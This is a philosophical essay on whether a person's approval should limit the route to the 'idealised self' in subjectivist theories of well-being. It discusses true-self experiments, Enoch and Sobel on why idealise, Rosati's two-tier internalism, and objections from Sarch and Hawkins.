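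Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, judged the replication a success after expert review, though one reviewer was surprised that the effect varied with which set of stories people read. In one exception, about 59% of those who read about a boss changing for the worse chose the true self as the source, compared with 44% of those who read about a boss changing for the better. The average rating for bad changes was also slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants did not generally treat them as foreign to the person. Disliking a change makes people less inclined to see the true self in it, but doesn't always stop them from seeing it there.

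### Whose rejection counts in the intuition

These results leave open whether the person's own rejection of a change also matters. In the standard example, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people think the craving is no part of her true self, and philosophers have usually explained this by saying that she rejects it. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues against this explanation by reversing the case. In his version, Sandra feels a strong aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it so that she could fit in with her friends. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, but people tend to see the aversion as part of her true self.

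Knobe adds a case in which neither desire seems good or bad. Sandra keeps being drawn to one university subject, but whenever she thinks about it, she concludes that she ought to study another. He says that most people locate her true self in the urge rather than in her considered judgement. He gives no figures for this case, so it deserves less weight than the replicated studies. If he is right, it is harder to base an approval constraint on ordinary ideas about the true self, because what a person approves of on reflection would often not reflect their true self as most people understand it.

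We can also reverse the example of the novel. Suppose that a book that contains no falsehoods turns egoists into altruists, and that an egoist learns with horror that it would work on him. He rejects the altruist he would become as firmly as the altruist rejects the egoist. If the intuition were about acceptance, the two cases should seem equally troubling. But most people would probably say that the second book had brought out the best in him. A critic who relies on the first case and ignores the second may be objecting to egoism rather than to the lack of acceptance.

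Talking about what the person really values, instead of her true self, doesn't help. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) describe earlier findings that judgements about what someone values, and even about whether she is happy, seem to depend on whether the person judging thinks her behaviour is morally good.

### Changes for the better also alter identity

But dislike does not explain everything. In all five studies in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), people considered moral traits more important to identity than any other mental traits.

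| Participants | What they imagined | Result for moral traits | Next highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | Brain surgery leaves a man without one mental capacity | 4.8 on a 7-point scale of disagreement that he is still the same man | 3.7 (memories and desires) |
| 209 | A pill removes a single trait | Person 60.7% changed | 51.8% (personality) |
| 318 | A soul moves into a new body | 4.73 on a 7-point scale of agreement that the trait moves too | 4.21 (memories) |
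| 118 | A true self survives reincarnation | Each trait chosen over a personality trait in 58.5% to 89.0% of trials | Each chosen in 5.9% to 46.6% (personality) |
| 79 | An old friend has changed over 40 years | True self 62.3% altered | About 45% (personality) |

In the pill study, participants thought that a person who lost their psychopathy would be 73.6% changed, while one who lost their empathy for others would be 64.3% changed. Hardly anyone can have disliked the cure for psychopathy. In the study of the old friend, the seven moral changes for the worse, such as becoming cruel, averaged about 65%. The seven for the better, such as becoming generous, averaged about 60% if we include becoming spiritual. So bad changes have only a slightly greater effect than good ones.

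Other research fits this pattern. Heiphetz and colleagues (2018) cite an experiment by Tobia in which adults thought that fictional characters' identities changed more when the characters became worse than when they became better. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes work by Prinz and Nichols in which both positive and negative moral change disrupted identity more than memory loss did. *The Aesthetic Self* found that changes in taste in music and art can have a similar effect when each participant considers just one change.

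These experiments asked different questions, and people seem to answer them differently. When asked whether someone is still the same person, people count any large change in values against it, even a change for the better. Some who say "not the same person" may only mean that the person has become very unlike his old self. People are more likely to say that a change shows who someone really is when they approve of the change. Someone cured of psychopathy may therefore seem both greatly changed and more truly himself.

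Premise 4 does not single out manipulation on either reading of "accepting a self as one's own". If accepting a self means judging it to be the same person, the premise applies to great moral improvements as well as to the work of hypnotists. If it means seeing one's true self in the result, the verdict depends partly on whether one likes that result.

### The actual person's own verdict

A defender of premise 4 can object that most of these participants were judging other people, while the premise concerns what a person would say about herself. The evidence suggests that people judge themselves in much the same way. Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2019) cite a study by Molouki and Bartels in which people treated moral traits as defining their own selves too. Strohminger and colleagues (2017) report in a review that people across cultures see the true self as good, whether it is theirs or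 someone else's. In Lee and Feldman's sample, people rated "my true self is morally good" at 82.8 out of 100, and rated the average person's true self at 71.8.

Still, the same influence matters differently in the two cases. If an onlooker thinks that the egoist isn't really the altruist because the onlooker disapproves of egoism, we have reason to discount the opinion, since the onlooker's values have no special bearing on what is good for the altruist. Her own values do, at least for a subjectivist, so she can admit without embarrassment that she rejects the egoist because she hates egoism. But her rejection then shows only that the egoist's values conflict with hers, not that the novel manipulated her. She might reject an improved self just as firmly if it had given up something she loves.

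Another gap in the experiments is that neither Strohminger and Nichols nor Lee and Feldman compared the same change brought about honestly and by manipulation. In a direct test, some participants would read about an altruist who becomes an egoist and others about an egoist who becomes an altruist, and in each group the cause would be either long reflection or hypnosis. If people thought the egoist who became an altruist through hypnosis was less himself than the one who did so through reflection, the route would matter to them even when they liked the result. That finding would support the thought behind premise 2, that manipulation is objectionable in itself. To support premise 4 as well, the experiment would have to vary whether the person had agreed to the hypnosis.

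Until someone runs such a test, the objection is stronger if it is based on path dependence rather than on what feels like oneself. One hypnotist could leave the fully informed nurse with a love of wealth and another with a contempt for it, and the two selves would give her opposite advice about the job in property. A defender of an unconstrained account would have to choose between the routes or leave the question open, even if the nurse would be delighted to become either woman. But this argument shows only that the theory needs a way to choose between routes, and her approval is only one candidate.

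## What justifies idealising, and whether it limits the route

A subjectivist could keep the hypnotised nurse from counting as the nurse's idealised self by adding a clause to his theory that excludes hypnosis. But he would need to justify that clause, and he could do so better if it followed from his reason for idealising. Changes that do nothing for that purpose would then have no place on the route. If the purpose itself depended on what the actual person accepts, the theory would already contain an approval constraint.

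### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that most subjectivists have no good reason to idealise. Sobel, who replies to him, explains the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time can make her watch more reliable by charging the battery and having the mechanism cleaned. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what her watch shows. If the time were whatever her watch showed, she would have no reason to clean it, since any reading would be right.

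Good conditions for judgement usually matter because they help us detect facts that don't depend on our judgement. We trust a witness who saw an accident in daylight over one who saw it at night because daylight makes it easier to see what happened. An idealising subjectivist can't justify full information in this way. On his view, something is good for a person because her idealised self wants it, so there is no fact about her good, independent of those wants, for full information to help her detect. Someone who believes in such independent facts can use an idealised self to find them, but is no longer a subjectivist.

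If the idealised self were an instrument of this kind, a person's disapproval of the route would hardly matter. Cleaning a watch can make it more accurate even if its owner objects. The most natural reason for idealising would therefore count against requiring the person's approval, but subjectivists cannot use that reason.

He might say instead that idealising gives more plausible results. A theory based on actual desires seems to recommend petrol to Williams's drinker, and an idealising theory does not. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that the results are good, but replies that many possible theories would give equally good results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. He also suspects that subjectivists are adjusting the idealised self until it agrees with what they already believe is good for people. An approval constraint adopted because it handles the egoist novel well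 would raise the same suspicion, especially if its defender would ignore the constraint when a novel turned egoists into altruists.

Sobel doubts that subjectivists chose full information to get the answers they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed self would want, and someone rigging a theory would be unlikely to choose an ideal whose results he couldn't predict. This is a good defence of the subjectivists' honesty, but it doesn't yet explain why what a fully informed self would want should have any authority.

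### Existing practice

The philosopher David Lewis suggested that idealising follows the way people already justify their judgements about value. For example, a couple unsure whether they would like living in the country may rent a cottage there for a month, and will trust what they want afterwards more than what they wanted before. Enoch accepts that people do this, but he thinks they do it because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that some things are good independently of what anyone wants, and that closer acquaintance helps to reveal which. If he is right, the practice gives subjectivists no support, because it rests on a belief they reject.

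A subjectivist can reply that ordinary thinking about value is partly confused, and propose keeping the practice without the belief. Enoch concedes that his argument does not work against a revisionary theory of this kind. Sobel points out that this makes Enoch's conclusion much weaker than it first appears, because Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all offered their theories as revisions of roughly this kind.

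A subjectivist who relies on practice should also take the limits on the route from practice, and practice gives only patchy support to an approval constraint. When a man learns that his business partner has been stealing, we think his new wish to end the partnership is better founded than his old trust, even if he had begged his accountant not to tell him. We also discount what people want when they are drunk, even if they were keen to get drunk. In both cases, how the change came about matters more than whether the person agreed to it.

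Approval seems to matter more when people are deciding what to live for. Suppose a nun would lose her vocation after a year among rich and amusing people who thought religion absurd. Few of us would conclude that she is wrong to stay in her convent, or that she must spend the year with them before her vocation counts. But we might only be respecting her right to run her own life, and we could do that while thinking she would be better off elsewhere. In practice we don't clearly separate these two thoughts, so a revisionary subjectivist would have to decide which to keep.

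### What people already want

Williams's justification is more directly connected with approval. According to Sobel, Williams holds that any rational person who deliberates already has a general interest in being factually informed, so giving her information serves something she wants. If the same reasoning covers other improvements, someone who wants to be more patient should have a patient idealised self, and someone who does not want to lose her altruism should not have an egoistic one.

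This is the most direct argument from a reason for idealising to an approval constraint, but it may undermine the requirement of full information. A man may want to be well informed in general and still want not to know the date of his death. Both wishes are part of his motivation, and Williams's justification doesn't determine which should take priority.

Some people also care little about the truth. A widow, for example, might gladly have her memory altered so that she could go on believing her husband had been faithful. If her idealised self is given information only because she wants it, that self may be as deceived as she hopes to be. Williams could say that a rational person would want to know. But that standard of rationality applies to her whatever she wants, so her approval would no longer be what justifies including the information.

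Sobel rejects Williams's justification, though he agrees that a person's good must connect with her. Enoch thinks this demand counts against idealising. Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do, and Railton wanted a person's good to engage her. Enoch takes both demands to concern people as they actually are, and concludes that subjectivists would have kept to actual desires if those had given acceptable results.

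Sobel answers that a good can surprise a person without being alien to her. Parents who tell a child to try something because she might like it appeal to what would please that child. A traveller who asks local people where to eat doesn't worry that their answers might give him alien desires. But people are already alienated from some of their actual desires, as Sandra is from her craving for heroin. If the aim is to avoid alienation, it would be strange to give that craving authority just because she has it.

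He is surely right about restaurants, but he says only that people are typically not alienated from what they would want if they knew more, and his examples concern matters in which people expect to stay much the same. The altruist who dreads the egoist novel is a less typical case. If concern about alienation helps justify idealising, we need a way to check that the idealised self hasn't become alien to the actual person. Rosati's two-tier internalism is such a check, and she also defends it with arguments from justification and autonomy. Sobel would resist her proposal, but thinks it prevents alienation much better than deferring to every actual desire.

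### Wanting the option as it really is

Sobel's own answer to Enoch uses the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable. Sobel accepts that she wants to marry him. But she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and would lose the desire if she understood what it would be like. Subjectivists think that getting something benefits a person because she wants it, so they have good reason to ask whether she really wants that thing. Information helps because it gives her what the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

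On this view, information does help to track an independent fact, as cleaning the watch does, but the fact is what the marriage would be like, not whether it would be good for her. Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster might clear her palate between flavours and be equally hungry for each, and the testers might vary the order. None of this requires any idea of which flavour ought to win. Each precaution helps her to taste the ice cream as it is, and her preference then determines the winner.

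A critic could say that the taster learns only about means from the test. She already wanted an enjoyable flavour, and has now discovered which one it is. The same may be true of the marriage, if the woman really wants a happy life with someone. Sobel replies that Enoch himself can't make this objection, because Enoch also demands a justification for treating desires for ends differently from desires for means. Other critics still can, and if they are right, the ice cream and marriage examples are little evidence about routes that change a person's ends.

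Sobel's reason for idealising doesn't depend on approval. Refusing to hear about her sweetheart's temper doesn't make the woman's picture of the marriage any more accurate. She might insist that she would rather marry him and never find out, but her informed self can consider that as a separate option. That self may even want it for her, if the illusion would last and make her happy. So her preference for ignorance can affect what is good for her, even though her idealised self knows what she would rather not know.

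The reason for idealising also justifies little beyond adding information. Theorists often make the idealised self calm, kind, strong-willed and consistent as well as knowledgeable. On Sobel's view, these further improvements are justified only if they help the person see her options accurately. Calm may pass this test, since a furious squash player might be unable to picture how he would feel the morning after hitting someone. Kindness is harder to justify, because a cruel man could know exactly what his victim would suffer and enjoy the thought. A planted love of wealth fails the test, so the subjectivist can reject the hypnotist's version of the nurse without asking how she feels about hypnosis.

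In some cases, idealising may not require more information. Sobel notes that Williams asks only that a person be free of false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately. The nurse can choose between two jobs without knowing the history of Mongolia or having a brain the size of a galaxy. But Joe might need such a brain to want or reject the world of tiny mirrors as it really is. The more unfamiliar an option is, the more this reason for idealising allows the route to change the person.

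Sobel's answer relies on accurate forecasts being possible, and he admits that it supports an idealisation only to the extent that the idealisation can provide them. His own argument that nobody could compare many possible lives from the inside therefore threatens his answer. The problem arises even with two possible first kisses, since nobody can have both.

Accuracy may also give us no basis for choosing between two selves. Suppose the altruist and the egoist she would become both know exactly what it is like to give away a fifth of one's salary and what it is like to keep it. The altruist wants to give the money away and the egoist wants to keep it. Each desires an option as it really is, so Sobel's reason for informing people favours both desires over an uninformed one, but neither over the other. He could say that the novel is superfluous if the altruist can understand generosity and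 selfishness without it. The egoist will answer that only the novel showed her how much of her generosity had been fear of other people's disapproval. If that is true, the novel gave her information about herself. We could then use an approval constraint to choose between the two selves, but its defender would have to justify it by something other than Sobel's reason.

Sobel mentions a different justification, in the spirit of David Hume. If reason discovers what is true and desires cannot be true or false, then a desire formed in light of all the facts has been influenced by reason as far as a desire can be. This justification would rule out surgery that simply installed a new desire, though it gives approval no more of a role than the perfect forecast does. Sobel sets it aside because Williams and Lewis, who require less than all the facts, don't seem to have had it in mind.

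### Idealising that subjectivism itself requires

Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders of idealising both overlook how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. He argues that the central idea of subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. His distinction between roles matters for the route to an idealised self, because a role that requires replacing a person's attitudes would permit very different changes from one that requires only clarifying them.

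For example, a man may value honesty and loyalty to his family, and never have noticed that they can conflict. Then his brother asks him for a false alibi. He knows all the facts, but he has to think about which value matters more to him. An idealised version of him would have done this thinking, but might otherwise know no more than he does. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, discusses two idealisations he calls coherence and consideration. Resolving the conflict would make the man more coherent, and thinking it through shows consideration, at least in the ordinary sense.

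Davies discusses a logical problem for subjectivism. On a simple theory, if someone's strongest desire is for her life to go badly, and it does, she gets what she wants. That means her life goes well, so she doesn't get what she wants. Davies says that theories based on a person's judgements about her own good can avoid this paradox, but proposes a new paradox that affects them too. Avoiding contradiction might be another reason to idealise, but it would not support an approval constraint. If a combination of attitudes makes the theory contradict itself, the theorist has to exclude it even if the person wants to keep it.

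If idealising is justified because it clarifies what a person already values, his approval of the route carries more weight. If he protests that the result has nothing to do with him, that is evidence, though not proof, that something went wrong. He might protest just as sincerely on first discovering that he would lie to a court for his brother, and admit a week later that it was true. There may also be nothing to discover. If his loyalty and honesty are evenly matched, he could become coherent by weakening either, and he may approve of only one of these changes.

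Letting the actual person's approval decide the route would need its own justification. Sobel mentions an argument by Michael Smith that theories in Hume's tradition have no reason to favour desires about desires over whichever desire is stronger. Suppose a woman wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. We might like her idealised self to have lost the malice and kept the wish, but both are desires of hers, and the malice may be stronger. Approval of a route is also an attitude towards one's future attitudes, so a defender of the constraint has to explain why this attitude should control all the others, which is a version of Enoch's question.

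### Subjectivism without idealising

Some subjectivists accept that they have no good reason to idealise and think they can do without it. On Donald Hubin's view, as Sobel describes it, only a person's actual desires for things as ends have authority. If the woman is disappointed in her marriage, this is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Chris Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), allows that satisfying an ill-informed desire can be good in itself, but counts the later frustrations against it. Someone who eats a dish he longs for but is allergic to gets a little of what he wants, but the reaction then frustrates his desires much more over several hours.

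Eden Lin makes a similar case in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019). He proposes that whether something would be good for a person in a certain situation depends on her attitude to it in that situation. On this view, Sobel's pineapple would be good for him because he would like it while eating it, and we can explain this without imagining that he knows all the facts.

Adaptive preferences seem harder to handle without idealising. People living under oppression often adjust what they want to what they can get, so a woman who was never allowed to study may be content not to. If only her actual attitudes count, she may appear to have everything she needs. Some subjectivists therefore ask what she would want if she were autonomous. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace her attitudes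 in this way. He holds that the most natural subjectivism without idealising can explain why her well-being shouldn't be restricted to fulfilling her adapted attitudes, and concludes that such cases count against idealising. His conclusion would appeal to anyone reluctant to tell oppressed people that their real good depends on what someone with a different upbringing would want.

If these philosophers are right, there is no route to an idealised self for an approval constraint to limit. But manipulation would still be a problem. Suppose the hypnotist offers to give the real nurse a love of wealth and find her a well-paid job in property. Afterwards she would actually love money and have it. On Lin's view, what is good for her in that situation depends on her attitudes there, so the money seems to count as good for her. If she enjoyed it enough, the change might, on this view, be the best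 thing that could happen to her. She may find this as hard to accept as being told to obey a hypnotised idealised self. A defender of approval could apply the constraint to her possible future selves instead.

### Authority by choice

On another view, idealised selves are advisers who have no authority until the actual person grants it. A woman can ask what she would want if she had read everything or lived for a thousand years, and the answers may interest her a great deal, but she decides how far to defer to them. She might put a lot of trust in a version of herself who had unlimited time to travel and observe other people's lives but was no cleverer than she is, and much less in one whose thoughts she could no longer follow.

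A puzzle about full information gives this view some support. Suppose a person should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. Once she is fully informed, she asks what she should do. According to the theory, she should do whatever a fully informed person in her position would do. She is already that person, so she learns nothing from this and has to choose without a better-informed self to copy. A theory based on desires can partly avoid this problem, since desires may arise without a decision. But if her desires conflict, she still has to decide which to act on. If an informed self must eventually choose for itself, the actual person may reasonably wonder why she has to leave the choice to that self.

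The view offers some comfort to a man who fears that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter books. He seems to assume that he would then have to accept Voldemort's values as his own, but if the idealised self's authority depends on his choice, he has only learned that he would become a monster in conditions he had thought ideal. He can reject the monster, and the parts of himself that would produce it, even if every procedure he trusts gives the same result. He can still make mistakes about means. If he wants gin and drinks petrol, he has failed by his own standards, whichever selves he listens to.

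Authority by choice resembles an approval constraint, but the man approves of a self, not necessarily of the route to it. A woman who hated her strict school might still trust the judgement it gave her, and the man might approve of every step towards Voldemort but refuse to listen to him at the end. The choice view also gives up much of what made idealising attractive. Railton could say that clear liquids were good for Lonnie whether or not Lonnie cared to listen to Lonnie-Plus. On the choice view, we can say this only because Lonnie already wants to feel better. If he and Lonnie-Plus disagreed about what to want for its own sake, Lonnie-Plus would have only the authority Lonnie had given him.

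An obvious objection is that the choice is arbitrary. If nothing makes it correct to reject Voldemort, the man could just as well toss a coin, and embracing Voldemort would be no mistake. Defenders can reply that even someone who thinks no career is uniquely right for him doesn't feel he is choosing between identical bales of hay. He isn't indifferent, and he draws on things he already cares about. Every subjectivist also has to accept some arbitrariness, because people begin with values that nothing outside them justifies.

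But this reply makes it less clear that the choice confers the authority. The man who rejects Voldemort probably hopes he isn't making a terrible mistake, which makes little sense if choosing is enough to make him right. If he could be wrong because he has misjudged what he already cares about, his existing values have authority before he chooses. He would want to know whether he had understood them properly, and subjectivists introduced the idealised self partly to answer that question.

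## Approval in ordinary good conditions: Rosati's two-tier test

An idealised self might have authority over a person even if she never chose to grant it, but lose that authority if she does not care at all what it thinks. Connie Rosati's *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) sets out a position of this kind and contains the most developed version of an approval constraint.

A year earlier, Rosati had complained that full information cuts a person off from her own good. As Norlin reports the complaint, a person may not share her fully informed adviser's concerns, and may also be indifferent to them. A difference in what they want is common and usually harmless. If Lonnie cares what Lonnie-Plus thinks, the advice about clear liquids gives him some motive to put up with the taste, but it would give him none if he did not care.

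### From simple internalism to two tiers

Rosati begins with a simple form of internalism about a person's good. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, describes internalism roughly as the view that something can add to a person's well-being for its own sake only if she is capable of caring about it. This condition excludes very little, because almost anyone is capable of caring about almost anything with enough hypnosis or brain surgery. A man who finds stamps boring could come to love them if a surgeon rewired his brain, so simple internalism gives us no grounds for denying that stamp collecting is good for him now.

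Strict internalism counts something as good for a person only if she can care about it as she is. This rules out the stamps, but also too much else. Someone who has never heard chamber music can't care about it until she hears some, and hearing it changes her a little. A man whose wife has just died may be unable to care about his work or his friends for months. It would be absurd to conclude that none of these things could be good for them.

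Some alterations must therefore count, and Rosati looks for those that are "nonarbitrary, nonalienated". The surgery on the man who dislikes stamps is arbitrary, because the surgeon could just as easily have given him a passion for beetles. It is also alienated, because the man has no reason to think that what he would want after the surgery has anything to do with him. Full information looks less arbitrary, since most people see some point in knowing more, but it may still produce a self whose concerns mean nothing to the actual person. A theorist would struggle to list the acceptable alterations in advance, because people differ in what alienates them. Rosati instead lets each person decide which alterations are acceptable, in conditions that people can actually reach.

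The result is two-tier internalism. Something, X, can be good for a person only if there are conditions C such that:

1. if she were in C, and were considering her actual situation as someone about to step into it, she would want X for her actual self; and
2. when she is in ordinary optimal conditions, she cares about what she would want for her actual self in C.

Condition 1 resembles Railton's question about what A+ would want for A. Condition 2 contains the approval constraint, which requires only that the person care about the opinion of the self who would recommend X. She doesn't have to care about X now, or even have heard of it.

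Ordinary optimal conditions are the best conditions people can normally reach for thinking about their own good. A person in these conditions is awake, sober and calm, and isn't overlooking readily available facts. According to Hawkins, Rosati also excludes delusion and clinical depression. A quiet morning would often be enough to meet these conditions, which don't require extraordinary intelligence.

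Suppose a nurse feels restless and has never considered midwifery. Let C be the state she would be in after three months on a maternity ward, with an accurate idea of the pay, the night shifts and how births can go wrong. In C, she would want her actual self to retrain, so condition 1 holds. When she thinks calmly about it now, she cares what she would want after those three months, as most people would, so condition 2 also holds and midwifery passes the test.

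Suppose that a property company runs weekend courses at which people sleep for three hours a night, chant slogans about wealth and applaud anyone who resigns from a job. By Sunday evening, the nurse would want her actual self to go into property. Condition 1 holds again, with C as her state that evening. But when she is rested and has been told what happens on these courses, she doesn't care what she would want at the end of one. Condition 2 therefore fails, so what she would want after the weekend cannot help to make going into property good for her.

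Property might still be good for her, since other conditions could pass the test, such as a month of honest work experience with an estate agent. So the test can reject one route to wanting something without ruling out that the thing is good for her. The result also depends on what the nurse knows about the weekend. If she had heard only that it was an introduction to the housing market, she might have been very interested in what she would want afterwards.

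To "care" in Rosati's sense, the person must be at least slightly inclined to want something for herself because she would want it in C. As Hawkins puts it, if the person came to see that her ideal self would want her to make a certain choice, she would have some motivation to make it. A man who is afraid of turning into a murderer may think constantly about what his murderous self would want so that he can prevent it, but that can't be the kind of caring Rosati has in mind.

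### Why the test stops at ordinary conditions

Rosati denies that her appeal to ordinary optimal conditions leads to a regress. The worry is that if the wants of an informed self count only because the person cares about them in these conditions, perhaps her caring should count only if she would endorse it in some further conditions, and so on without end. Rosati's reply is that people already think about which conditions to trust when they are awake, calm and reasonably well informed, and anyone who challenged this practice would have to think in the same state. Since the question arises in ordinary optimal conditions, they don't need to be endorsed from any others.

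This is a good reply to the regress, but it leaves open whether the conditions people approve of are good ones. Some calm and sober people trust astrologers. If a woman thinks, at her very best, that she should defer to whatever she would want after a favourable horoscope, her approval satisfies condition 2 even though the conditions she approves of are very poor.

Rosati can accept this because she offers the test as necessary, not sufficient. Passing it is often easy. The nurse cares about what she would want after a good night's sleep, and she might then want herself to buy a motorcycle. Both conditions would be met, though buying it may still be very bad for her. A complete theory of her good would also have to explain why some conditions are better than others. The test only rules out candidate conditions, and it rules out full information for anyone who, thinking calmly, doesn't care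 what she would want if she knew everything.

### Five arguments for the link

Rosati offers five arguments that a person's good must be linked in some such way to what she can care about. One starts from judgement internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges something to be good for her will be at least slightly moved to pursue it. Hawkins warns that this view is easy to confuse with the claim that whatever is in fact good for a person must be able to move her. If judgement internalism is true, people are moved by whatever they believe to be good for them, even when they are wrong. A man who believes that a month without food will purify him feels drawn to fasting, but this doesn't show what his real good must be like.

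An argument from the metaphysics of value is stronger. It is hard to see what could make something good for a particular creature if the creature's own responses had nothing to do with it. Tying a person's good to what she could care about makes it an ordinary fact about her psychology. But this supports only the claim that her good depends in some way on her responses. A hedonist can explain her good by the pleasure she feels, without mentioning idealised selves or whether she respects their opinions.

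The argument from justification comes closer to condition 2. It seems that to justify a claim about what is good for someone, we should be able to justify it to her. If a friend tells the nurse that she would want to work in property after one of those weekends, the nurse can reasonably reply that this is no recommendation. We can't justify anything to her by appealing to an idealised self whose authority she rejects on reflection. But a claim can be well justified even if the person it concerns won't accept the justification. A doctor may have excellent evidence that drinking is ruining a patient's life, and the patient may dismiss it while calm and sober. Rosati would have to say that evidence about a person's good differs from other evidence in this respect. On a subjectivist view it may, but then the argument will mainly persuade people who are already subjectivists.

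#### "Ought" implies "can"

The next argument is that if something is good for a person, she ought, other things being equal, to care about it. It makes no sense to say that someone ought to do what she can't. So if something is good for her, she must be able to care about it.

Which form of internalism the argument supports depends on what "can" means. A man who speaks no Hungarian can speak it in the sense that he could learn, but he can't speak it this afternoon, and it would be unreasonable to blame him for failing to answer a question in it. If a person can care about anything that surgery could make her care about, the argument supports only simple internalism. If "can" means that she can care about the thing at once, the argument supports strict internalism, which implies that chamber music isn't good for someone who has never heard any. Rosati needs a sense in between, and it is reasonable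 to say that a person can come to care about something if, starting from ordinary good thinking, she could get there by steps she would take seriously.

But a person may be able to care about something without approving of the conditions under which he would come to care about it. A teenager who despises opera might come to love it after four evenings of it, yet have no interest now in what he would want after those evenings. He is able to care about opera in the sense the argument needs, but those conditions do not meet condition 2. The argument also assumes that the relevant "ought" applies to caring, when it may apply to choosing instead. Hawkins thinks that a severely depressed woman has reason now to try to end her depression, whether or not she realises it. We could say that she ought to accept treatment without saying that she ought, in her present state, to care about the life that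 would follow.

#### Autonomy

The argument from autonomy begins with the idea that a creature's good must suit the kind of creature it is. Human beings can step back from what they want, ask whether to go on wanting it, and shape their lives accordingly. If a person could be led to a good only by bypassing this ability, that good would suit a different kind of creature. A person's good must therefore be something she could be led to by exercising her own judgement, starting from the judgement she already has.

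This explains the form of condition 2. The idealised self may know far more than the person does, but the person decides, in ordinary optimal conditions, whether its knowledge is the sort she would defer to, and so she governs her own improvement. The same point explains what is wrong with the weekend course better than an appeal to ability does, since the nurse is able to become someone who loves money. The course is objectionable because its organisers don't care whether she would think the method a good one.

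"Ought" implies "can" is therefore the weaker of the two arguments for approval, but the argument from autonomy has difficulties too. We can respect a person's choice without thinking it the best one for her, as with the nun in her convent. Rosati needs autonomy to limit what is good for a person, not just what other people may do to her. Babies aren't autonomous but still have a good, so if her argument works, it must be because becoming autonomous changes what can be good for someone. That is possible, since a baby has no view of who should look after it, whereas an adult who had no say in where she lived would be missing something. But having no say would be one bad thing in her life among others, so autonomy could be a very important part of a person's good without being a condition on the rest of it.

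### Sarch's objections

Sarch concludes that none of the five arguments succeeds. He agrees with Rosati that two tiers are the best way to formulate the intuition behind internalism, but argues that two-tier internalism is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. A substantive theory states what is good for people, such as pleasure or the satisfaction of desire.

In *On the Objectivity of Welfare* (2009), Sarch argues that philosophers often reject objective theories of welfare because they tacitly accept some form of internalism. He argues that one form, internalism about reasons, is incompatible even with the subjective theories it seems to favour, such as hedonism and desire theories, which tie welfare to people's responses. He takes this as a reason to give up this form of internalism. His own theory combines happiness with success, and he holds that welfare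 must have at least some component that doesn't depend on anyone's psychological responses.

Hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, could conflict with two-tier internalism. Suppose a mathematician, thinking calmly, cares about nothing except proofs. She has no interest in what she would want under any conditions that would lead her to want pleasure for herself. Hedonists will say that the pleasure she gets from a hot bath is good for her, but the two-tier test implies that it can't be. A theory based on informed desire has the same problem with anyone who is indifferent to her informed self, since the theory makes that self's wants decisive whether she cares about them or not.

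A theorist could remove the inconsistency by writing condition 2 into the theory, so that an informed self's wants determine a person's good only if she cares about them in ordinary optimal conditions. People who care about no improved self's opinion could still have a good, because ordinary optimal conditions can themselves serve as C, and nearly everyone cares about what they want when they are thinking clearly. If such a person has toothache, he wants it to stop and cares about that want, so relief can be good for him. But nothing could then be good for him beyond what he already wants for himself when he is thinking clearly.

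This answer keeps the test consistent with one kind of theory, but only because that theory was built around the test. Independent support for the test would have to come from Rosati's five arguments or the intuition behind them. In *Why should Welfare ‘Fit’?* (2017), Dorsey accepts that virtually everyone finds it plausible that a person's good should resonate with her, but he is surprised by how little reason we have to believe it and tries to supply some. Hawkins thinks he overstates the problem, because people drawn to internalism are seldom much moved by the supposed counterexamples. But she concedes with regret that intuitions on this question seem irreconcilably divided.

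### Maud, Martha and the selves they trust

Hawkins accepts some kind of internalism but rejects the two-tier test. She thinks of a person as facing many possible continuations of their life. The best continuation is the one with the greatest net value, and the best choice is the one that moves the person towards it. Even the best continuation may not be very good, and it may come only after a great change. Hawkins thinks someone could know exactly what that life would contain, and what it would be like for them, without being even slightly motivated to choose it. She gives two examples, only one of which assumes hedonism.

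Miserable Maud, whom Hawkins borrows from the philosopher Guy Fletcher, is a religious ascetic. She believes that pleasures come from the devil and arranges her life to have very few of them. She occasionally feels some pleasure anyway, though her attitudes dampen it. If hedonism is true, her best choice may be to start changing her religious beliefs. She could remain religious, but she would need a religion with a more accepting view of pleasure. Hawkins thinks that telling Maud how much she would enjoy herself afterwards would give her no motivation to change.

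In Hawkins's example, Miserable Martha has bouts of serious depression. Between them she is an artist, and she suspects, correctly, that some of the quality of her work comes from what she gains from her depressions. A medicine would end the depressions, but it would also alter her personality slightly and make her art much worse. She could then have healthy relationships, which are impossible for her now, and succeed at other things that would gratify her just as much. Hawkins assumes here that art, achievement and relationships are all good in themselves, and that Martha's best possible life is one in which she takes the medicine. Hawkins thinks it quite likely that the facts about that life wouldn't move Martha at all, even between depressions, particularly if Martha can't identify with the person she would become.

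So far, these cases count only against the idea that facts about a person's future good must move her directly. Rosati doesn't hold that idea, and she devised the two tiers partly to avoid it. Maud may be unmoved by the prospect of pleasure and still care what she would want in C. If her way of life depends on a belief about the devil, it may be no more secure than the drinker's desire for the bottle of petrol. She might well care what she would want if she knew the truth about the devil. But she might also regard curiosity about that truth as one of the devil's methods, and so distrust any self that has satisfied it.

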